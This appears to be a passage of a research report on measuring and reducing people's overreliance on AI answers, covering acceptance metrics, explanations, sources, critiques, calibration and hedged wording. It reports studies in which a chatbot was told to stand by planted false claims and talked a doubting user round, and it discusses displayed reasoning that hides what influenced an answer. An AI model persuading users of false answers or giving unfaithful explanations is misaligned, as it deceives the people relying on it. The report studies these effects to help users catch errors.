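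Reweighting also changes which problem causes more error. People rejecting right advice now accounts for 9 of the remaining 16.6 percentage points of error, and wrong advice accounts for 7.6. An intervention that made users more suspicious of every answer could easily lower their accuracy, even if it reduced the accepted-error rate.

This calculation assumes that people behave the same way whether the AI is wrong half the time or a tenth of the time. But people may be more suspicious when half the answers are wrong, so the accepted-error rate could be higher than 76% in ordinary use. The calculation also assumes that people working alone would do equally well on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If people and the AI struggle with the same questions, people will less often know the right answer when the AI is wrong.

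### Reliance on generated text

These metrics require a clear answer that the user can accept or reject, so they don't suit tasks such as drafting a letter or planning a trip. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several alternatives for these tasks, including edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. A small distance between the AI's draft and the final version means the user kept most of the draft.

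Edit distance measures how much of an AI's draft people keep, which may have little to do with whether they accept its mistakes. A doctor who changes "50 mg" to "5 mg" in a long AI-drafted letter has caught a dangerous error by deleting one character. Another doctor might rewrite every sentence in a more personal style and leave the wrong dose in place.

Similarity measures compare the wording, structure or meaning of two texts. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people each wrote two pieces about a short story by O. Henry, one with an AI suggestion and one without. As a baseline, the researchers also compared the unaided pieces with the suggestion other participants had seen for the same task.

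Everyone was writing about the same story, so without a baseline, overlap in meaning could be mistaken for heavy borrowing. Aided pieces scored 0.676 out of 1 on this measure, but unaided pieces scored 0.642, and the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing the suggestion did increase overlap in wording (from 0.093 to 0.108), structure (from 0.025 to 0.042) and positive or negative tone (from 0.040 to 0.092). These increases were modest, and the researchers call their tests exploratory.

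Most of the effect came from an analytical task in which the AI supplied a complete answer. On a creative task, where it supplied bullet points, only tone became significantly more similar. People may copy less from an outline, but the tasks also differed, so either could explain the difference. The suggestions contained no errors, and Welzel and Vincent say they measured adoption, not overreliance.

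Acceptance by component comes closer to measuring overreliance. The tester splits the output into claims and counts how many false ones remain in the user's final version. Liu and colleagues planted 11 false details in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, then scored each participant by the share that remained. A low score may be partly luck, because someone who writes a very short summary will leave out some errors without noticing them. Counting corrected, omitted and retained errors separately is therefore better.

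Marking this kind of work takes time, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to find the errors that remained in the travel plans. A model can do this more easily when the planted errors are known in advance than when it has to judge whether an entire document is true. An expert should still mark a sample by hand, because if the model misses errors, users will look more careful than they were.

Testers can track source clicks and follow-up questions to see whether users tried to check an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that high reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance even when other metrics look good. But users who already know the answer have no need to click, and testers can learn little from clicks unless they also know whether the answer was right.

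### Traces of careless acceptance

Liu and colleagues tested whether behaviour during a task reveals overreliance before anyone marks the result. The 77 participants, from two universities, had 15 minutes for each exercise. A chatbot based on GPT-4 gave them plausible false information and was instructed to stand by it when challenged. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers divided the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar ones and compared the groups with participants' overreliance scores.

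Five patterns emerged:

- **Copying.** On the travel task, people who overrelied more made five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often taking whole paragraphs. People who overrelied less made one to three and sometimes edited the pasted text.
- **Reading the task first.** On the summary and travel tasks, people who overrelied less often spent time reading the instructions or the article near the start.
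- **Going back to the chatbot.** While ranking survival items, people who overrelied more returned to the chatbot's answer for each item. The others read its answer and then finished the ranking themselves.
- **Editing.** On the summary task, people who overrelied more scrolled quickly and pasted long passages, while the others corrected particular words and phrases.
- **Hesitating, then asking the chatbot.** Nine people paused for a long time during the ranking task, questioned the chatbot and ended up accepting its answer.

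The last pattern shows that doubting a chatbot's wrong answer does not protect users who raise the doubt with the same chatbot. One participant said the chatbot had "convinced" them after they discussed their disagreement. The chatbot's instructions to persist made this outcome more likely, though, and raising the doubt might have helped if the model had admitted its mistake.

The copying result is less informative than it looks because copying and the overreliance score partly measure the same thing. A person who pastes a paragraph with three planted errors will have three errors in the final version unless they remove them. Pasting a whole paragraph is also an efficient way to use a correct answer, and the experiment does not show how well copying would identify overreliance when most of the output is sound.

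Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same patterns, and that they have too little data to build a predictive model. An organisation could reasonably use frequent unedited pasting to choose which documents to review, but it would be unfair to treat it as proof that an employee was careless.

### Evidence from real conversations

Recorded conversations avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. Biswas and Lin studied 98,007 conversations that users had either shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. A language model classified each user's reply to a chatbot's answer. A reply counted as "checking" if the user asked for a source, the grounds for a claim or a confirmation, and as "challenging" if the user disputed or corrected the answer.

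Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies that followed a claim or recommendation they could have checked, and continued without visible scrutiny in the rest. Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users checked or challenged at least about 71% of the answers. Conversations with this much scrutiny were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

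Users did not necessarily overrely in the other 71.3% of cases. The researchers did not know which answers were wrong, and accepting a right answer is appropriate. Users may also have checked answers in a search engine or a book, which the records would not show. The classification is also uncertain. One person reviewed samples of the replies that the model had labelled as checking or challenging and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

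Counting source clicks can also mislead, because a low click rate may simply mean that users had nothing to click. In these records, 31.9% of answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, since about a third of the detections in a small review were false, and the exported records may have dropped some links. A tester measuring source clicks should therefore count only answers that came with a source.

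An organisation can learn more from its own records because it can find out which answers were wrong. After an expert has marked a random sample to estimate the error rate, a reviewer can trace what users did with the wrong answers. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 100 real errors from normal work. The reviewer would need to see the documents or decisions that followed, because a conversation often ends without showing whether the user acted on the last answer.

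### How a test can mislead

Too many planted errors can make a useful tool look worthless. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. The AI was right on 86% of a larger set of reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw the advice without explanations were 55.5% accurate before seeing it and 53.9% accurate after.

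These participants' relative AI reliance was only 29.6%, meaning they rarely followed the AI when they should have. Their relative self-reliance was 71.9%. If these ratios are reweighted for an AI that is right 86% of the time, on the same assumptions as in the worked example, accuracy is about 65%. The advice would then have helped considerably, and the main problem would have been under-reliance. Planting errors at a realistic rate makes this reweighting unnecessary but requires many more answers. A less demanding option is to give two groups different error rates and see whether they behave differently.

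Low stakes can also distort the result. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. These participants may accept mistakes they would catch in their own work. In Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles, participants rejected about twice as much wrong advice when they received money and feedback. Instructions can distort the result too. Liu and colleagues told participants to complete the tasks with the chatbot and to take the experiment seriously, or their pay might be reduced, which probably led some to use the chatbot more than they would have otherwise.

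Laboratory studies can also underestimate overreliance, because people who know that researchers are watching may check more carefully than they would on a busy afternoon. Testing employees on their usual tasks, with their usual deadlines, removes some of the doubt about whether a result is too high or too low.

Self-reports are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, 22 people reported using the suggestion on the creative task and 15 on the analytical one, although the text became more similar mainly on the analytical task. Measures of wording cannot detect ideas that some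 people may have taken from the bullet points, so both self-reports and text similarity are incomplete measures of reliance.

Questionnaires are still useful for studying habits, especially in writing, where there is often no right answer to score reliance against. But the 20-item scale in Hossain and Nawmi's survey cannot estimate how many wrong claims students accept. Satisfaction is even less informative. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed an experiment on choosing cars in which people found searching with a language model more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate.

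Finally, a tester needs to subtract a baseline, the number of mistakes people would have made anyway. Liu and colleagues had participants do the ranking task both with and without the chatbot, but not the other two, so the results for those two do not show how much the chatbot added to people's errors. In the worked example, people accept 76 of 100 wrong answers but would have got 40 of those questions wrong alone. At $200 per mistake, the accepted errors cost $15,200, of which only $7,200 is due to the wrong advice. The baseline should be whatever people would otherwise use, which for most office questions is a search engine or a colleague.

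## Helping users check answers with explanations, sources and critiques

Explanations can make an AI's answer easier to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they help people check the answer. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a path from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path.

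In another of their examples, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the sentences that most influenced it, which praise the special effects. But the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlights will accept the wrong label with more confidence than before.

Even a good explanation may help people confirm a correct answer without helping them show that an answer is wrong. For example, a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A path to one exit also doesn't show that this exit is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to every exit to check that. Similarly, when a chatbot recommends one supplier and lists its strengths, the buyer learns nothing about the other suppliers.

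Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the 24 where the explanation didn't let people verify the answer, 21 showed no such gain. The other three did, but people in those experiments also gained from seeing just the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern fits well with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. But they judged which explanations did so after the outcomes were known, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

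Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in their maze experiments. Drawing the AI's path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but were no better than giving no explanation, presumably because people had to trace each step on the maze themselves.

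In a small exploratory test, the interface coloured the suggested path through a maze blue from the point where it broke through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. Most tools can't be expected to match this result, because a system that can detect an illegal move could withhold the answer. But software can often check part of an answer, for example by flagging a citation that matches no case in a legal database.

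### Explanations and links in chatbot answers

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether those reasons help. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly.

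Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and half of them were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
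| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the wrong answer sounds more likely. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. When people saw both explanations and sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

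The best choice depends on how often the assistant errs. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get 72% of questions right with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. Sources alone would beat explanations alone only if the assistant was wrong on more than about a quarter of questions. But these percentages give equal weight to rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one. For a question about a drug dose, where accepting a wrong answer does far more damage, sources alone could still be safer.

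Sources also add little time. When people saw sources without an explanation, they spent about 0.2 minutes longer on right answers and 0.5 minutes longer on wrong ones. If sources had the same effect in the running example, staff would accept 70 wrong answers a week instead of 80. The company would save $2,000 a week, and staff would do less than four hours of extra work.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and participants clicked on at least one link in about 26% of the cases where they had any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for people who had none. Participants chose whether to click, so opening a source may not account for the whole difference. Even people who clicked accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the links were genuine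 and relevant and most of the information in the sources was accurate.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it didn't). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The contradictions had arisen by chance, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Users also can't rely on contradictions to spot errors, since a better model may give a consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

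Asking a chatbot for further explanation may make people more confident without changing the answer. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for a step-by-step explanation. The final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, while confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

### Evidence in the same window

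People read evidence more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents one click away in the same window. Most (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened neither.

Explanations made people less likely to read the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw different kinds of explanation. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the evidence less and the explanation more. These correlations were weak, but they suggest that users who are more likely to accept a mistake are also less likely to look at the evidence.

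Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, and explanations made no significant difference to either figure. These results look much better than those for Theta, but rejecting the AI's verdict was easier here because participants could choose "do more research" without working out the right answer. Every group also had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to the good result.

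Evidence can be genuine and relevant but not enough to check the answer. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking which non-Swedish actress starred in a certain film. The system answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a passage confirming that she was in it. To spot the mistake, the user has to know that Vikander is Swedish, which the passage doesn't mention.

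The researchers gave 95 people ten questions of this kind, each with an answer, and three of the answers were wrong. When people saw only the main passage, they agreed with 61% of the wrong answers. When they also saw the missing background, they agreed with 47%. Agreement with right answers barely changed (89% and 88%), so the background did not just make people more suspicious of every answer. Highlighting the important sentences did not reduce agreement with wrong answers any further.

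This experiment used a small, old model and background passages that were known to contain the missing fact. A real system has to find that fact itself, and may fail to. People were also more confident in their wrong judgements when they saw the background (3.89 out of 5, versus 3.55 without it), though the difference did not meet the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance.

Citations can also make a wrong answer look well supported. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent language and citation practices can both hide factual errors from people judging a model's output. Similarly, in Warren and colleagues' experiment, which left out the names of the sources, some participants looked for other signs of quality and gave more credit to evidence that contained statistics, although they did not know where the numbers came from.

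### Passages compared with model explanations

A model's summary of the evidence could save people a lot of reading if it helped them check claims as well as the evidence itself does. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people in five equal groups. Each person judged whether 20 claims, based on Wikipedia and written to fool readers, were true. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

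| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations were faster, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. A company that measured only average accuracy and speed would miss this and choose the explanations. Showing both explanations and passages took 2.7 minutes per claim and brought no significant improvement, although with 16 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

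Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with larger groups and a newer model. Their 162 participants checked details, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a model's explanation.

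Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. It was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. Participants accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of all answers, respectively. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted can be worked out from these figures:

**wrong answers accepted = (acceptance rate − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6**

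For explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%. The table gives the results for all three groups and the share of right answers that people rejected.

| Shown with the answer | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 60% | 2% |

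Suppose a team has to check 1,000 extracted details, of which 100 are wrong. At these rates, about 60 errors would get through with explanations and about 19 with paragraphs. Checking with paragraphs would take roughly two hours longer, and the team would wrongly reject about 140 correct details instead of 17. The extra time and rejections are worthwhile if someone can recheck the rejected details and an undetected error would spoil the dataset, but not if errors are harmless and rechecking takes a lot of work.

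The experiment probably understates how useful model explanations can be. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer. People therefore trusted its justifications because they thought they were reading independent checks. The model still objected to some wrong answers, and it might have objected more often if it had been instructed to look for errors.

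In an exploratory analysis, accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. Accuracy with the paragraphs fell in between, probably because three paragraphs can't contain everything needed to judge a summary of a whole article.

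### Arguments for both sides, and critiques

Having the model also argue against its answer can make explanations less one-sided. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT write a case for and a case against each claim, and showed people both without a verdict. Compared with showing a single explanation, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that the single explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it got right. Weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, overall accuracy was about 69%, slightly below the 74% for the single explanation.

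A model can argue well for a false claim. In one case, ChatGPT supported the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, when he ranked fifth, by simply repeating that he ranked third. When people saw arguments for both sides, they most often decided by judging which was more convincing. Two-sided arguments seem most useful when each side includes facts that the reader can look up.

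A critique is easier to check because it points to a particular flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique notes that the kingdom is in a video game. A reader can confirm this by finding the mention of Minecraft in the story, without thinking of the objection first.

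People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them with the model's help. When a writer had deliberately made a summary misleading, they also found the intended flaw 50% more often. The model supplied about as many flaws as people found unaided, so people with help must have found only about half that number themselves. They may have searched less, or the model may have already pointed out the obvious ones.

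A valid critique proves that a summary has a flaw, but a summary that receives no valid critique may still have flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even their larger models could recognise flaws that they did not state.

The model had to critique every summary, even a perfect one, so its objections could be false. Users would soon learn to ignore a tool that always objects, as operators ignore an alarm that is usually false. The researchers trained the model to estimate separately whether a summary had a flaw and whether a critique was valid, and a developer could use such estimates to hide weak objections. But the participants' job was to find flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether critiques would stop a busy employee from accepting a wrong answer.

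### Why displayed reasoning may not show how the model got its answer

Some assistants display a chain of reasoning, which is a set of written steps leading to the answer. The model generates these steps as text, just as it generates the answer, so they may not show how it actually reached that answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes Warren and colleagues' experiment, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find the explanation coherent) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and may then make users more confident in the answer than they should be.

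In their experiments on explanations, Kim and colleagues got Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when that answer was wrong. These explanations were much like what ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked it the question. If a model can argue fluently for either answer, its explanation alone can't show why it gave the one it did.

Goyal and colleagues' system answered about 76% of questions correctly whether or not it had all the passages the questions required, so it must often have relied on something else, such as facts learned in training or a shortcut that happened to work. A user who saw a passage next to the answer would naturally assume the answer came from it, and would sometimes be wrong.

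Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, because the model generates each new word from the text so far. But the reasoning may still leave out something else that influenced the answer. For example, if a user's hint leads the model to favour an answer, the model could write a tidy derivation that never mentions the hint.

For a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters less than it might seem. Fok and Weld argue that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the user can verify the answer with it. If every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion is right however the model found it. A list of the numerical weights in a large model could be perfectly faithful and still not help anyone decide whether to accept an answer.

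A mistake in the reasoning is harder to interpret, because the answer may still be right. A user who finds a faulty step should treat the answer as unproven, and still has to work out the correct one. Whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer matters more to someone who wants to predict where the system will fail next. For example, an auditor can't conclude that a model ignores applicants' ages just because its explanations never mention age.

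### Choosing what to show

Whether a user needs an explanation, a source or a critique depends on how they could find out that the answer is wrong. They are also more likely to use the aid if checking seems worth the effort.

| How the user can check the answer | What to show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Against one or two passages | The passages next to the answer, with a link to the full source | They leave out an exception or a necessary fact, or the user sees a citation and doesn't read it |
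| Against a whole document | The full document and specific critiques | Reading takes too long, and critiques can be false or miss the main flaw |
| By running or recalculating it | Tests with expected results, or a calculation with its inputs visible | The tests miss the case that matters, or the inputs are wrong |
| Not at all, or only much later | Evidence for and against each serious option, without a single verdict | Users choose the better-written case, or reject good advice |

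When the assistant answers a question about the company's travel policy, it should show the relevant clause and any clause that limits it. The explanation should be short, or hidden until the user has seen the clauses, because Warren and colleagues found that people read less evidence when they had an explanation. A system that chooses passages by their similarity to the answer, as Irons and colleagues' system did, may miss a passage that contradicts the answer. Searching with the user's question as well should make this less likely.

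None of these experiments involved code or spreadsheets, so the advice on running an answer rests on the maze argument. A test is like the drawn path because the user can see whether it passes without understanding how the program works. It is also as one-sided as the path, since a failed test usually reveals a fault but code that passes every test may still be insecure. The expected results should come from the user or another independent source, because a model that misinterprets the task may repeat the mistake in its tests.

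Forecasts and questions of taste are the hardest to check. If the assistant predicts that a new product will sell well, nothing on the screen can show that it is right, and a long explanation will probably just make the prediction more convincing. The assistant should list the facts behind the prediction separately, such as last year's sales or a competitor's price, so that the user can check them, though the product may not sell even if they are all correct.

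## Showing users when an answer may be wrong

Sources and critiques make an answer easier to check, but few users have time to check every answer. They also need to know which answers are doubtful. An assistant can signal doubt with a standing warning, hedged wording, a confidence score, or highlighting on doubtful passages.

A signal helps users decide which answers to check only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In the running example, suppose the assistant flags 150 of its 1,000 weekly answers, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. If staff check every flagged answer and catch those 60 errors, 40 remain. At the usual accepted-error rate of 80%, staff accept 32 of them, and the weekly loss falls from $16,000 to $6,400, plus the cost of 150 checks. If the lack of a flag reassures staff into accepting all 40, the loss is $8,000 plus the same checking cost. If the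 assistant instead flags 150 answers at random, only about 15 of them will be wrong. Staff who check those but trust every unflagged answer will accept about 85 mistakes and lose about $17,000, more than they lost without flags.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and about 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right (75%), then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). It is overconfident by 15 percentage points in the first group and perfectly calibrated in the second. Researchers often average the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

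**expected calibration error = 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points**

A model can be calibrated and still not show users which answers to check. The company's assistant is right 90% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "90% confident" to every answer, but staff couldn't tell which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

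### How well models' confidence tracks their errors

A developer can get a confidence figure by asking the model to state one, using the probabilities it computes for each word as it writes, or asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers agree. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used word probabilities for three models that are now old, the newest being a version of GPT-4o. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the correct answer had the higher confidence 75% to 78% of the time (the AUC), compared with 50% by chance, so the probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong.

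Newer models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked leading models to state their confidence on multiple-choice questions and graded them with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In the simplest version, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 70% of the time gets its best average score, 0.21, by stating 70%. Always stating 100% worsens its average to 0.30.

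Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.103) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst (0.367). Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and those that used more reasoning effort generally did better, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence for preventing overreliance, although it could make users doubt right answers.

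A model's confidence can still be informative on problems at the edge of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and estimate its chance on each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. The AUC of its estimates was about 71%, meaning that a conjecture it settled had about a 71% chance of having received a higher estimate than one it didn't. A mathematician could use such estimates to decide which problems to try first, but AUC doesn't measure whether the model settles 80% of the conjectures to which it gives an 80% chance.

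Users may learn much less from cautious phrases in an answer than from a confidence figure. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested both models on ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the AI is not a physician, had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful, so the disclaimer would have been almost no help to a patient trying to spot a dangerous answer.

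### What the signals do to acceptance

Three experiments measured separately how signals affect people's acceptance of wrong answers and of right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 online workers difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. In an experiment on hedging, included in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* used eight similar questions with 192 people and answers from GPT-4o-mini, again half of them wrong.

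| Signal | Task | Wrong answers accepted, without and with the signal | Right answers accepted, without and with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | Reasoning | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Hedge in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") | Medical | 56% → 48% | 92% → 89% |
| Impersonal hedge ("There is uncertainty, but...") | Medical | 67% → 52% | 95% → 83% |
| Number for the whole answer | Medical | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% |
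| Highlighted words | Medical | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% |
| Highlighted words | Reasoning | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |

The reasoning figures exclude cases where the advice matched the person's first answer, and the hedging figures compare hedged and unhedged answers that the same people saw. Changes within a row are therefore more informative than differences between rows. Several of the changes could be due to chance.

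### Standing warnings

A standing warning is the easiest signal to add because the developer writes it once and shows it with every answer. Since the warning is always the same, it cannot show users which answers are more likely to be wrong. At best, it makes them more careful in general.

In the reasoning task, a reminder to verify the advice seems to have made people more selective. The ratio of their use of right advice to their use of wrong advice rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, the reminder made people move less towards the AI's figure but did not clearly help them tell good advice from bad.

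In the best-known negative result, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Half the students also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

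The trial is weaker evidence against warnings than its title suggests. The researchers designed every case to be ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake. Few students followed the advice even without a warning, so a warning could not have reduced that number by much. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have more than halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them.

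Other results are discouraging too. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, an instruction to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice improved performance in only one of four experiments. In *But it sounded confident*, disclaimers on medical chatbot answers were only modestly and inconsistently associated with people's willingness to seek a second opinion. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source before people read a misleading AI-generated article. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the article's claims.

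Any benefit may also wear off, because users may learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants typically finished in about ten minutes, which may be too short to show this effect. In the running example, staff would see a standing warning on 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones each week. A warning can even make a product look more trustworthy. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, one participant liked the disclaimer on a medical voice assistant because "real companies always have a disclaimer".

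A warning about a known weakness is more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and others in which describing where an AI tended to fail helped people detect errors in three domains. If the company finds from its own sample of answers that its assistant is poor on tax rates, it should warn staff about those answers but not about the holiday answers.

### Hedged wording

In the hedging experiment, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" of half the answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". First-person hedges raised participants' overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, but people without any AI did about as well, at 74%. Participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers that had a first-person hedge, while people without the AI got about 35% of the same questions wrong.

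The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges still helped with an AI that was wrong half the time, but they would do harm with an assistant that is right 90% of the time. If people reacted as they did in the experiment, an impersonal hedge on every answer would make them wrongly reject about 10.5% of all answers but would prevent only about 1.5% from being wrongly accepted. The net loss would be about 9% of answers, compared with about 2% for first-person hedges.

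The exact phrase a model uses to express confidence strongly affects how often people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on a model's answer instead of looking the question up. They never relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Few writers would expect "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" to differ this much, so developers should test phrases on users before linking them to confidence levels.

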